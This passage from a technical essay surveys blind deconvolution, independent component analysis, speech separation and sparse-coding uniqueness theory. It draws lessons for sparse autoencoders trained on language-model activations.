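Walden and Hosken showed in 1986 that these series are not Gaussian, and geophysicists often describe them as roughly Laplace. Painter, Beresford and Paterson (1995), in *On the distribution of seismic reflection coefficients and seismic amplitudes*, found tails even heavier than Laplace in data from 14 Australian wells. The coefficients closely followed Lévy-stable distributions with an index between 0.99 and 1.43. A Lévy-stable distribution is Gaussian when its index is 2 and has infinite variance when its index is lower. A few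 of the largest coefficients therefore dominate the varimax norm, however long the series is, which may help explain why MED favours the largest reflector.

MED requires heavy tails, but Lévy-stable variables, like Laplace ones, are almost never exactly zero, so neither distribution produces isolated spikes. *Estimating the distribution of primary reflection coefficients* (Velis, 2003) used logs from Argentine wells that gave a coefficient every 20 centimetres, with 8,400 to 11,700 measurements per well. Most such coefficients are small, but they still describe real changes in the rock. The distribution also differed between eight stretches of a single well, although Velis notes that short samples and outliers could explain some of the difference.

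The independence of reflection coefficients is also doubtful. Painter and colleagues found long-range dependence, where coefficients far apart in a well are still related. *How reliable is statistical wavelet estimation?* (Edgar and van der Baan, 2011), however, cites an earlier study by Walden and Hosken for the view that reflectivity is uncorrelated to a first approximation. Any correlation misleads MED. If the reflectivity is a filtered version of some independent series, the filter with the highest kurtosis undoes that filtering along with the wavelet, and the output is spikier than the true reflectivity.

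### Why the blurred signal can cost less than the true one

MED estimates an inverse filter. Another approach estimates the filter itself and the spikes together, by minimising the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the spikes. As with an SAE's dictionary, one has to fix the filter's scale, commonly by requiring the absolute values of its entries to add up to one (‖h‖₁ = 1).

Under this rule the penalty never favours the truth over the claim that there was no filter at all. Every sample of y is a sum of terms hₖxₙ₋ₖ, so its absolute value is at most the sum of the terms |hₖ||xₙ₋ₖ|. Adding this up over all samples gives

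‖h * x‖₁ ≤ ‖h‖₁ · ‖x‖₁ = ‖x‖₁.

Assuming that there is no filter and that the spikes are the recording y itself reproduces the data perfectly, as the true filter and spikes do, and gives the same or a lower penalty. For example, the filter h = (0.5, 0.5) and the true spikes x = (1, −1) produce the recording y = (0.5, 0, −0.5). The penalty is 2 for x but only 1 for y, because the two echoes cancel where they overlap.

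This problem persists across many penalties and ways of fixing the scale. *A fundamental pitfall in blind deconvolution with sparse and shift-invariant priors* (Benichoux, Vincent and Gribonval, 2013) proves that the only global minima are trivial for a large family of costs that reward sparsity in the filter or the source and do not change under shifts. Many researchers had blamed the scale ambiguity or the non-convexity of the problem, which can leave an optimiser stuck in a poor solution. The theorem shows that the cost function itself is at fault, so even a perfect optimiser would return a useless answer.

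A second trivial explanation shows why shifts matter. The recording y is a sum of shifted copies of h, each multiplied by an entry of x, so the triangle inequality gives ‖y‖ ≤ ‖h‖ · ‖x‖₁ for any norm that shifting leaves unchanged. If we require ‖h‖ = 1, we can use the whole recording, rescaled to norm one, as the filter, with a single spike of size ‖y‖. The ℓ1 norm of that spike is again no larger than that of the true x. MED's one-spike solution is of this kind.

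The table gives the L1 penalty on the spikes for each explanation, using the same two-sample filter as before. In the second example, the echoes are far enough apart that they don't overlap.

| True spikes | Rule for the filter | Truth | No filter | Everything in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Absolute values add up to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | Squares add up to 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
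| (1, 0, 0, −1) | Absolute values add up to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, −1) | Squares add up to 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |

The true explanation never scores better than all the alternatives. But in the last row it scores better than "no filter", and the only explanation that beats it needs a filter as long as the five-sample recording. We can exclude that explanation if we know the filter is shorter.

### The same failure in photographs

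A photograph blurred by camera shake is a sharp image convolved with a blur kernel. The gradients of a sharp image, which are the differences between neighbouring pixels, are mostly sparse, though the image itself is not. *Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* (Levin, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) examined why a sparse prior on gradients had failed to remove blur. The penalty is the sum of |gradient|^α over the image. Natural images correspond to an α between 0.5 and 0.8, which favours sparsity more strongly than L1 (α = 1).

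They blurred a photograph slightly and compared the penalties of the two versions with α = 0.5. The blurred version had the lower penalty in over 97% of 15-by-15-pixel windows and in every 45-by-45-pixel window. The sharp version had the lower penalty only near strong edges.

Edges are an exception, as the filter (0.5, 0.5) shows. A step from dark to light has a single gradient of 1. Blurring splits it into two gradients of 0.5, which raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41 at α = 0.5. A bright line one pixel wide has gradients of 1 and −1. Blurring turns them into 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. Blurring makes gradients less sparse, which raises the penalty, but also smaller, which lowers it. The second effect is usually larger in natural images, which are full of fine texture.

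A more accurate prior would not have helped. Levin and colleagues note that the failure remains even when the gradients really do follow the assumed distribution, because the single most probable image under such a prior is a completely flat one. The optimum of a sparse objective can therefore be wrong even when the sparsity assumption is right. (SAE objectives can also have wrong optima, for instance when features occur together.)

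### Ways to avoid the trivial answer

Since a global minimum can be useless, some researchers look for a good local one. Benichoux and colleagues give an empirical method for checking whether useful local minima exist. The result of such a search depends heavily on the starting point. *A Clearer Picture of Blind Deconvolution* (2014) proves the no-blur result for every blur kernel and a range of gradient penalties. It also points out that an iterative method starting from the blurred image cannot reach the exact solution.

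More is known about the local minima when the filter is short and the spikes are sparse. Zhang, Lau and colleagues (2017) limited the filter's length and required the squares of its entries to add up to one, which places the filter on a sphere. They found that the spurious local minima are close to shifted copies of the true filter, cut off where they run past the allowed length and possibly with the sign reversed. Apart from the cut-off, such a copy differs from the true filter only in shift and sign, which is harmless. *On the Global Geometry of Sphere-Constrained Sparse Blind Deconvolution* (2019) proves this result about the minima for an idealised case, in which either shifted copies of the filter are nearly uncorrelated with one another or the spikes form a long and sufficiently sparse random series.

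*Structured Local Optima in Sparse Blind Deconvolution* (2018) describes the conditions of the original proof as rather restrictive. It guarantees that, for a generic filter of length k, a descent method that escapes saddle points finds a filter close to a shifted and cut-off copy of the true one. The guarantee requires a suitable starting point, a long enough recording, and spikes in less than about k^(−2/3) of the samples. For a filter of 1,000 samples, ignoring constants, this allows a spike in one sample in a hundred. About ten echoes may then overlap at any time, so the theory covers much harder cases than isolated echoes.

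Kuo and colleagues made the trade-off between the filter and the spikes explicit. The number of echoes that may overlap grows roughly with the square root of the filter's length if the filter barely resembles its own shifted copies, but can't grow with length if it closely resembles them. Seismic data fit these conditions badly because a smooth wavelet is nearly identical to itself shifted by one sample, and well logs show a coefficient at almost every depth. Users also have to choose the filter's maximum length. *Blind Image Deblurring with Unknown Kernel Size and Substantial Noise* (2022) warns that shifts combined with cut-off edges can easily make algorithms fail.

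Levin and colleagues proposed changing the estimator instead. The joint method looks for the most probable pair of image and kernel. They recommend looking for the most probable kernel alone by marginalising over the image, which means adding up the probability of every image that could have produced the photograph with that kernel. With the no-blur kernel, only one image fits a noiseless photograph. A kernel that blurs removes some frequencies, so every image that differs only in those frequencies fits equally well, and the true kernel's total includes the probabilities of all these images.

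They show that this estimate approaches the true kernel as the image grows, if the image follows the prior and the best kernel is unique. A larger photograph supplies more data while the kernel stays the same size. The joint method doesn't benefit from a larger photograph, because each new pixel of data adds an unknown pixel of the sharp image. An SAE with an L1 penalty resembles the joint method, since it uses a single code for each activation while fitting the dictionary.

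Marginalising gave Levin and colleagues acceptable results even with a Gaussian prior, so they concluded that the choice of estimator matters more than the choice of prior. But the Gaussian version determines only how strongly the kernel passes each frequency, so it cannot distinguish the kernel (1, 0.5) from its reversal (0.5, 1) without further constraints.

For sparse priors, practical algorithms can't compute the sum over all images exactly, so they approximate it, usually by treating the pixels as independent. Wipf and Zhang (2013), in *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution*, argue that this approximation is so severe that the original justification no longer applies. They prove that the approximate method is equivalent to a joint estimate with an unusual penalty that couples the image, the kernel and the noise level. They argue that the method succeeds because this penalty helps the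 search avoid bad local minima. They also conclude that the best prior is the one that most strongly distinguishes sharp images from blurred ones, even if it describes natural images poorly. If they are right, a realistic model of the sources can be a worse choice than an unrealistic one.

### Checking an answer by drilling

Geologists can check the sparse objective's answer by drilling a well. The well log gives a reflectivity series, and convolving it with a proposed wavelet predicts the trace a survey should record there. Adjusting the wavelet until the prediction matches the real trace gives an estimate of the wavelet that does not assume sparsity. Researchers who train SAEs on a language model have no comparable measurement of its true features.

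Edgar and van der Baan used such well ties to test the kurtosis method on surveys from the North Sea, all with bandwidths comfortably above the limit of 1.6 octaves. In the first survey, the well tie gave a wavelet rotation of 98 degrees, and the kurtosis method gave 84. In the second, the well tie gave 58 degrees and the kurtosis method 36. Van der Baan had found earlier that errors of up to 20 degrees make little difference to the wavelet's shape, so the first result, with an error of 14 degrees, is good, and the second, with an error of 22, is borderline. Both estimates showed a large rotation that an interpreter needed to correct. At 90 degrees, for example, the peaks of the trace fall inside rock layers instead of at their boundaries.

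The wells are an imperfect check, because two wells close together can imply different corrections and a well tie assumes that the wavelet stays the same over the interval it covers. In the first survey, the kurtosis method estimated a rotation of 84 degrees near the surface and 66 to 69 degrees further down. The well could not confirm this change because its log covered only 0.6 seconds of the trace, while each estimate used a 3.3-second window.

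## Voices at a cocktail party and the limits of unmixing by statistics

Minimum entropy deconvolution uses a single recording. When several microphones record the same voices, ICA can search over weighted sums of the recordings, and the theory of this search is much more complete. If the voices are independent and reach the microphones without delays or echoes, mathematicians know exactly when the mixing is identifiable.

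### The steps of ICA

ICA first centres the data by subtracting each microphone's average, then whitens them. Let C be the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each microphone and the covariance of each pair. We can factor it as C = UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one and the diagonal matrix D holds the variance along each of them. The whitened data are

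z = D^(−1/2)Uᵀx,

so whitening measures the recordings along these directions and divides each result by its standard deviation.

Take the two speakers from before, with columns (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and suppose that their voices are independent and have variance one. The directions are then the two diagonals of the plot, (1, 1) and (1, −1), with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5. Whitening gives

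z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

These are uncorrelated, but each still contains both voices at equal strength. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would separate them. The covariance doesn't determine this angle, because whitened data have the same variance in every direction. A mixing matrix for n speakers and n microphones has n² unknown entries, and the covariance matrix gives only n(n + 1)/2 equations. The remaining n(n − 1)/2 unknowns are the angles of a rotation.

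FastICA finds the rotation one direction at a time:

1. Start with a random direction w of length one.
2. Replace w with E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)]w, where g is a nonlinear function with derivative g′.
3. Divide w by its length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until w stops changing, apart from its sign.

With g(u) = u³, the algorithm searches for extreme kurtosis, and step 2 becomes E[z(wᵀz)³] − 3w. The projection wᵀz is a weighted sum of the sources, and the update changes the weight qᵢ of source i to Kᵢqᵢ³, where Kᵢ is that source's excess kurtosis. If two voices have the same excess kurtosis and start with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger falls from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and then 0.0004 over three updates. MED's cubing step favours the largest echo in much the same way. The algorithm also works for light-tailed sources, because a negative Kᵢ only flips the sign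 of the weight.

To find the next source, the algorithm starts again, and in every round it removes any part of w that lies along the directions it has already found. This doesn't interfere with finding the remaining sources, because the sources' directions are perpendicular after whitening. Users often choose a g that grows more slowly, such as the hyperbolic tangent, because a few extreme values can dominate an average of fourth powers.

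### Comon's theorem

If both sources are Gaussian, both values of K are zero, so the update returns the zero vector wherever it starts. No other choice of g would help. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with variance one is proportional to

exp(−s₁²/2) · exp(−s₂²/2) = exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

and s₁² + s₂² is the squared distance from the origin. This is why rotating such sources leaves their distribution unchanged. For two Laplace sources the exponent contains |s₁| + |s₂| instead. The lines of equal density are then diamonds, whose corners lie on the axes we are looking for.

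Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that an invertible mixing matrix with independent, non-constant sources is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian (as stated in Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*).

The proof uses an older result, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. So if an unmixing matrix produces independent outputs, any source that appears in two of them must be Gaussian. If only one source is Gaussian, it can't appear in two outputs either, because it would be the only source they share and would make them correlated. Each source therefore has its own output, and the unmixing is correct up to order and scale.

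Comon's theorem doesn't require sparsity, but it doesn't take the order of the samples into account. *Survey of Sparse and Non-Sparse Methods in Source Separation* (O'Grady, Pearlmutter and Rickard, 2005) describes the SOBI algorithm, which also uses covariances between recordings at different delays. Such methods can separate even Gaussian sources if their frequency content differs.

### More speakers than microphones

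With three speakers and two microphones, A has no inverse and Comon's theorem doesn't apply. The columns of A may still be identifiable. Wang and Seigal cite an earlier result showing that they are if no source is Gaussian and no two columns lie along the same line.

Kurtosis helps to explain how this can work without an inverse. In any direction t, the undivided kurtosis of the data is

κ₁(t·a₁)⁴ + κ₂(t·a₂)⁴ + κ₃(t·a₃)⁴ + …,

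where aⱼ is the column of source j and κⱼ is its undivided kurtosis. One can estimate this polynomial from the data and then work out which fourth powers it consists of. With two microphones the polynomial has only five coefficients, too few to determine three columns with two unknowns each, so one needs averages of higher powers. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of microphones.

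When there are more sources than microphones, even one Gaussian source can make the mixing matrix impossible to identify. Wang and Seigal give an example with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in which the third source is Gaussian. The same data could come from a mixture whose third column is (1, 2), because the other two sources may contain Gaussian parts that make up the difference. But they prove that almost all matrices can still be identified with one Gaussian source if there are at most n(n − 1)/2 sources for n microphones. The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) has a similar limit of n(n + 1)/2 sources. For a layer of 512 neurons, such as the one Bricken and colleagues studied, the lower limit is 130,816 sources, so the theory allows a great deal of superposition if the features are independent.

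These results assume unlimited data. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much data is needed for ten sources and two sensors. The ten columns are equally spaced, 18 degrees apart. The analyst knows the spacing, the number of sources, their distribution and the length of the columns, so the only unknown is how far the whole arrangement has turned. Because the sources are non-Gaussian, this angle is identifiable up to the 18-degree spacing. A random guess has an error below 4.5 degrees half the time, but any method needs at least 60 million observations to guarantee that error three times out of four.

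The data in this example don't look Gaussian, since every projection has an excess kurtosis of 0.6. But because this value is the same in every direction, it contains no information about the angle. The even spacing means that no other statistic of this kind below the twentieth order does either. With two sensors, the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of sources. The rate that Xiao and colleagues derive implies that, when there are many sources, each additional one multiplies the sample size by between about 4.6 and 21.

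Equal spacing is an extreme case, and less regular columns would leave some information in lower-order statistics. Sparsity would make a much larger difference. If each of the ten sources were silent 99% of the time and there were no noise, about 91 of 1,000 observations would contain exactly one active source, or about nine on each of the ten lines. Only about four would contain more than one. This would almost always be enough data to find every column. The mixing is identifiable with either kind of source, but it is much easier to recover when the sources are sparse.

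### Why the mixing matrix isn't enough

Even when the columns are known, linear filters can't separate all the voices if there are more speakers than microphones. A linear filter outputs a weighted sum of the recordings, and to isolate one speaker, its weights must be perpendicular to the columns of all the others. With two microphones, only the zero vector is perpendicular to two columns that point in different directions. For the three speakers with columns (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), subtracting the second recording from the first removes the third speaker but leaves half of the first voice minus half of the second. With n microphones, a linear filter can remove at most n − 1 speakers whose columns are linearly independent.

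Wang and Seigal therefore treat recovering the mixing matrix and recovering the sources as separate tasks. Recovering the sources requires using sparsity to choose among the combinations of voices that fit each recording. One option is to choose the combination with the lowest L1 norm, which for two microphones never needs more than two active speakers. This gives the wrong answer whenever three people are audible at once, so it helps to find a representation of speech in which that rarely happens.

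### Making sound sparse

A spectrogram is such a representation. To compute one, a program cuts a recording into short overlapping windows and measures the strength and phase of each frequency in each window. This gives a grid with one cell for each combination of time and frequency. Most of a voice's energy falls in a few cells, because speakers pause often and much of the sound consists of frequencies that are multiples of one basic pitch. Two people talking at the same time can therefore be loud in different cells.

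Zibulevsky and Pearlmutter (2001), in *Blind Source Separation by Sparse Decomposition in a Signal Dictionary*, built a general method on this idea. They describe each source as a sparse sum of patterns, such as wavelets, from a dictionary chosen in advance. They estimate the mixing matrix and the sparse coefficients together by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a smoothed L1 penalty. As in an SAE, the method needs an extra rule to fix the scale.

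In one test, Zibulevsky and Pearlmutter mixed three short artificial signals into two recordings. Each signal consisted of only two or three patterns from a dictionary of 448. Two versions of the method recovered the signals with errors of 0.09% and 0.02%. Two of the signals had a correlation of 0.34, so sparsity can work even when the signals aren't independent. However, the search converged reliably only when it started within 10 to 20% of the right answer. Zibulevsky and Pearlmutter suggest finding such a starting point by clustering.

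A test on music suggests that the choice of representation can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The test used seven recordings, each a different mixture of the same seven five-second fragments from commercial CDs. Three standard ICA algorithms, including Infomax, had errors of 7 to 9% on the raw recordings. Running Infomax on the spectrogram coefficients instead reduced the error to 0.9%. The sparse objective proposed in the same study reduced it only a little further, to 0.67%, and took 30 minutes instead of 5.

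### Sorting cells by speaker

If only one voice matters in each cell, one can separate the voices without inverting anything. Yılmaz and Rickard (2004), in *Blind Separation of Speech Mixtures via Time-Frequency Masking*, do this for any number of speakers with two microphones. Their method, DUET, also allows for the small delay between a voice's arrival at one microphone and at the other. It works as follows:

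1. Compute a spectrogram for each microphone.
2. In every cell, divide the second microphone's value by the first's. The size of the ratio gives the relative loudness at the two microphones, and its phase gives the delay.
3. Count how often each combination of loudness and delay occurs, giving louder cells more weight. Each speaker produces a peak, because all of that speaker's cells have roughly the same ratio.
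4. Assign each cell to the speaker whose peak fits it best.
5. For each speaker, set everyone else's cells to zero and turn the result back into sound.

The pattern of ones and zeros in the last step is called a mask. The microphones must be very close together, because a phase repeats after a full cycle and a long delay would look like a short one. Yılmaz and Rickard placed theirs 1.75 centimetres apart in their recordings.

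They scored each separated voice by taking the energy the mask kept from that voice, subtracting the energy it let through from other voices, and dividing the result by the voice's original energy. A perfect mask scores 1. In their own listening tests, a voice with a score of 0.8 sounded perfect, and one with a score of about 0.6 was on the border between "minor artifacts or interference" and "distorted but intelligible". For comparison, they computed the best possible mask from the separate recordings of each voice, which DUET does not use.

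| Voices | Conditions | DUET | Best possible mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Room without echoes | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| 3 | Room without echoes | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| 4 | Room without echoes | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| 5 | Room without echoes | 0.62 to 0.68 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| 6 | Artificial mixture | 0.55 to 0.63 | 0.66 to 0.81 |
| 10 | Artificial mixture | −0.09 to 0.39 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
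| 3 | Office with echoes | 0.40 to 0.56 | 0.81 to 0.91 |

Even the best possible mask separates voices less well as speakers are added, because their voices overlap in more cells, but DUET's performance falls faster. With ten voices, much of the loss comes from assigning cells to the wrong speaker rather than from overlap that no mask could undo. DUET estimates the number of speakers by counting the peaks, and for some of these results Yılmaz and Rickard adjusted the settings by hand so that it found the right number.

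### Where sparse separation fails

The ten-voice mixture was "barely intelligible". *On the Window-Disjoint-Orthogonality of Speech Sources in Reverberant Humanoid Scenarios* (Schulz and Herfet, 2008) measured the effect of overlap in 20,000 three-second mixtures. Even with the best possible masks and no echoes, the wanted voice fell from about 50 times as powerful as the interference (17 decibels) with two voices to about 6 times (8 decibels) with five.

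Masking works poorly when sources fill every cell, even if there are only two. Rickard and Yılmaz (2002), in *On the Approximate W-Disjoint Orthogonality of Speech*, compared pairs of voices with pairs of independent white noises, which have energy at all times and frequencies. For two voices, one mask kept 87% of a voice's power and left it about 150 times as strong as the interference. Two Gaussian white noises of equal power overlap almost everywhere, so the best possible mask would keep 75% of one noise's power and let through 25% of the other's, for a score of 0.5. Independent sources therefore do not necessarily occupy different cells.

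With echoes, each microphone receives many delayed copies of every voice, so the mixing is a convolution, as in a seismic trace, with a separate unknown filter for each pair of speaker and microphone. In the office recording, the best possible mask still scored 0.81 to 0.91, so the voices remained fairly sparse. But the echoes spread each speaker's peak until it overlapped with the others, and DUET could no longer assign each cell to its speaker. Echoes also smear sound over neighbouring cells, which makes the voices themselves overlap more. Schulz and Herfet found that a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds roughly halved the power ratio of even the best masks, a drop of about 3 decibels.

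One way to handle echoes is to run ICA separately at each frequency, since convolution in time becomes multiplication in frequency. However, ICA returns the sources in an arbitrary order. This is harmless for a single mixture, but when the order differs between frequencies, one speaker's low frequencies are joined to another's high frequencies. O'Grady and colleagues describe a partial remedy that groups frequencies whose loudness rises and falls together, though they considered the problem open in 2005. Running ICA at each frequency also requires windows that are long compared with the echoes, and speech becomes less sparse when the windows are too long.

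### Learning from clean speech

Knowing more about the sources makes them easier to separate. In *Sparse Representations for the Cocktail Party Problem* (2006), Asari, Pearlmutter and Zador used sparse codes to separate sounds that reach a single ear. Their method is not blind, because they learned a small dictionary for each type of source, such as a cello or a harp, from recordings of that source alone. They also assumed that the listener knows where each source is and how the head and ear filter sound from that position.

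Most current systems learn to separate voices by training on examples. *Advances in Speech Separation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how neural networks have overtaken ICA and other statistical methods, which performed poorly in realistic conditions. To train such a network, researchers add together clean recordings of individual speakers. The network receives the sum and outputs one signal per speaker, and training reduces the difference between these signals and the clean recordings. Since the order of the outputs is arbitrary, a common approach called permutation-invariant training compares them with the recordings in every possible order and uses the best match.

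The standard benchmark, WSJ0-2mix, consists of mixed recordings of two people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a network called MossFormer2 improves the ratio of voice to everything else by 24.1 decibels on this benchmark, a factor of about 260. It needs only one recording, whereas DUET needs two. A single recording contains no differences between microphones, so the network has to rely on what it has learned about speech.

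That knowledge doesn't always transfer to other data. *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio* (2025) cites several studies in which models trained on WSJ0-2mix generalised poorly. Li and colleagues list echoes, background noise and an unknown or changing number of speakers as remaining obstacles, and DUET handled much the same conditions poorly.

Researchers can't use this kind of training to find a language model's features. A speech researcher can record one person in a quiet room, but nobody knows how to record one feature by itself, or has a list of the features to record. Li and colleagues list a few methods that train without clean sources. One of them, MixIT, adds two mixtures and trains a network to split the sum into parts that can be regrouped into the original two. Even with these methods, a person can listen to the output and hear whether it contains one voice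 or two.

Researchers could invent features, add them together and train a network to recover them from the sums. The network would learn the researchers' assumptions about how often features occur, how strong they are and which ones appear together. If those assumptions were wrong for a real language model, the network could fail as a speech separator can in an unfamiliar room, and researchers would have no equivalent of a clean recording to check its output against.

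## When a sparse decomposition has only one answer

Researchers have no clean recording of a single feature to check a decomposition against. A proof that no other sparse decomposition fits the same data would be one reason to trust it. This is easier to prove when the dictionary is known and only the code has to be found.

### Spark and coherence

Let D be a dictionary whose m columns are unit vectors in d dimensions. A code is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries. The spark of D is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero for some weights that aren't all zero.

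If two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the spark exceeds 2k, any set of at most 2k columns of D is linearly independent, so z and z′ must be the same code. If the spark is 2k or less, some set of at most 2k columns has a weighted sum of zero in which every weight is non-zero. Rearranging that equation so that each side has at most k terms gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

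In the example with three speakers and two microphones, no two columns are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. This guarantees a unique code when one speaker is active but not when two are, which is why the recording (3.5, 4) could have two explanations.

This argument allows negative entries, but most SAEs don't. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The spark is again 3. The three directions sum to zero, so a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) is the same point as a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). But if a colour may contain at most two of the three, in non-negative amounts, its code is unique, because every point except the origin lies on one of the directions or between one pair of them. Non-negativity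 didn't help with the three speakers because their columns all point into the same quadrant.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, because it means searching through combinations of columns. The mutual coherence μ is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns, and it gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose that q columns add up to zero with weights c₁, …, c_q, and that c₁ has the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with the first column gives

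c₁ = −(c₂⟨d₁, d₂⟩ + … + c_q⟨d₁, d_q⟩).

The right-hand side has an absolute value of at most (q − 1)μ|c₁|, so q must be at least 1 + 1/μ. A k-sparse code is therefore unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that L1 minimisation finds the code under the same condition, without searching through combinations.

### What the guarantees cover in Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, has activations with 2,304 dimensions. Researchers have trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on it, 32 for every dimension, with between 80 and 320 latents active at a time. The Welch bound limits how far apart so many directions can be:

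μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) = 0.0205.

Even a dictionary that reached this bound would satisfy the coherence condition only up to k = 24. In a random dictionary of the same size, the largest inner product among the 2.7 billion pairs of columns is likely to be about 0.13, which lowers the limit to 4. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained smaller SAEs, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M. The coherence condition could cover at most 15 active latents in a dictionary of that size. They also note that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, since a non-negative code can't represent a negative amount of a feature. Such a pair brings μ close to 1, so the guarantee covers at most one active latent.

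The codes of these SAEs may still be unique. In a random dictionary, every set of 2,304 columns is linearly independent with probability one, so the spark is 2,305 and every code with up to 1,152 active latents is unique. The coherence condition is much stricter because it uses only the largest overlap between any two columns and assumes that all the other overlaps are just as large and add up in the most harmful way.

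In a random dictionary, the overlaps have different signs and mostly cancel. Donoho and Jared Tanner calculated how many entries can be active if L1 minimisation only has to find most codes rather than all. When m is much larger than d, the limit is roughly d/(2 ln(m/d)), which is about 330 for Gemma. For 32 latents per dimension, their theory gives a more exact limit of about 315, or about 380 if the method uses the fact that the entries are non-negative.

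| Guarantee for 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions | Active latents | What it promises without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Spark, random dictionary | 1,152 | Every code is unique, but may be impractical to find |
| Coherence, lowest value possible | 24 | Every code is unique and L1 minimisation finds it |
| Coherence, random dictionary | 4 | Every code is unique and L1 minimisation finds it |
| Average case, random dictionary | About 330 | L1 minimisation finds nearly every code |

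SAEs with 80 active latents are well inside the average-case limit, and those with 320 are close to it. But the average case assumes that the directions are random and that the set of active latents is independent of the angles between the directions. Language models probably violate the second assumption. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. Sets of active features that are rare in the random model may therefore be common in real text.

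### Restricted isometry and noise

SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, so it isn't enough for a code to be unique when there is no error. A slightly different activation should also have a similar code. The restricted isometry property (RIP) ensures this. A dictionary has the property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with a given number of non-zero entries. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes.

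Suppose the property holds for 2k entries with δ below one, and two k-sparse codes both reproduce an activation to within an error of ε. The two reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, so the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. When ε = 0, the codes must be identical, which is the uniqueness result. If two columns have an inner product of 0.99, δ is at least 0.99 and the codes can differ by 20ε. The code is still unique without noise, but a small error can move activity from one latent to the other.

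If δ for 2k entries is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, L1 minimisation also finds a code whose error is at most a constant times the noise. Shi and colleagues explain why the restricted isometry property can guarantee recovery for larger k than coherence can. When there are many more columns than dimensions, coherence can only guarantee recovery for k up to about √d. Suitable random dictionaries satisfy the restricted isometry property when d is at least a constant times k·log(m/k), so k can grow almost in proportion to d.

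However, nobody can check the property directly for a large dictionary. In the Gemma example, with 80 active latents, this would mean testing about 10⁴⁹⁴ sets of 160 columns.

### Learning the dictionary from the data

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, so another dictionary with different codes might fit all the data equally well. This can be ruled out only if the data contain the sources in enough different combinations.

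Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the true dictionary has a spark above 2k. Their proof is short when only one source is active at a time. Suppose that each source appears alone in one data point, and that a second dictionary of the same size also explains every point with a single column. If it used the same column for two sources, their directions would be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. Each source therefore has its own column in the second dictionary, and the two dictionaries differ only in the order and scale of their columns.

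When k sources are active, the data points with the same active set lie in a k-dimensional subspace. A single point no longer reveals a column, but the overlaps between subspaces can. If some data points contain sources 1 and 2 and others contain sources 1 and 3, they span two planes that meet in a line, which is the direction of source 1. If sources 1 and 2 always appeared together, every subspace that contained one direction would contain the other, so intersecting the subspaces could not separate them.

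Hillar and Sommer prove that k + 1 random data points from every possible set of k sources are enough to determine the dictionary, up to order and scale. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces these points exactly with k-sparse codes must match the original. An algorithm that achieves this reconstruction has therefore found the right answer, though reconstruction in general does not guarantee this. For 73,728 sources and k = 2, the theorem requires 8.2 billion data points, about as many as Bricken and colleagues used. For k = 3 it requires 270 trillion, and for k = 80 the number has more than 270 digits.

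These numbers are sufficient, but much smaller ones may be enough. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data. They leave open whether any practical algorithm converges to the right dictionary.

The learned directions don't have to look meaningful. In one earlier experiment, researchers compressed small patches of natural images to half their dimension with a random matrix, then learned a sparse dictionary for the compressed data. The dictionary's columns looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, they recovered the striped, edge-like patterns that sparse coding normally finds in images. Similarly, interpretability researchers usually judge a latent by the inputs that activate it, not by the numbers in its column.

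If the sources are independent, much less data is needed. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, consider a square dictionary, with d sources in d dimensions. Each source is active with probability θ at each data point, independently of everything else, and its active values are random and symmetric around zero. They prove that a constant times d·log d data points determine the dictionary with high probability if θ is at least 1/d and below a fixed constant. When θ is close to 1/d, no method can succeed with far fewer points, because it takes about that many for every source to be active at least once.

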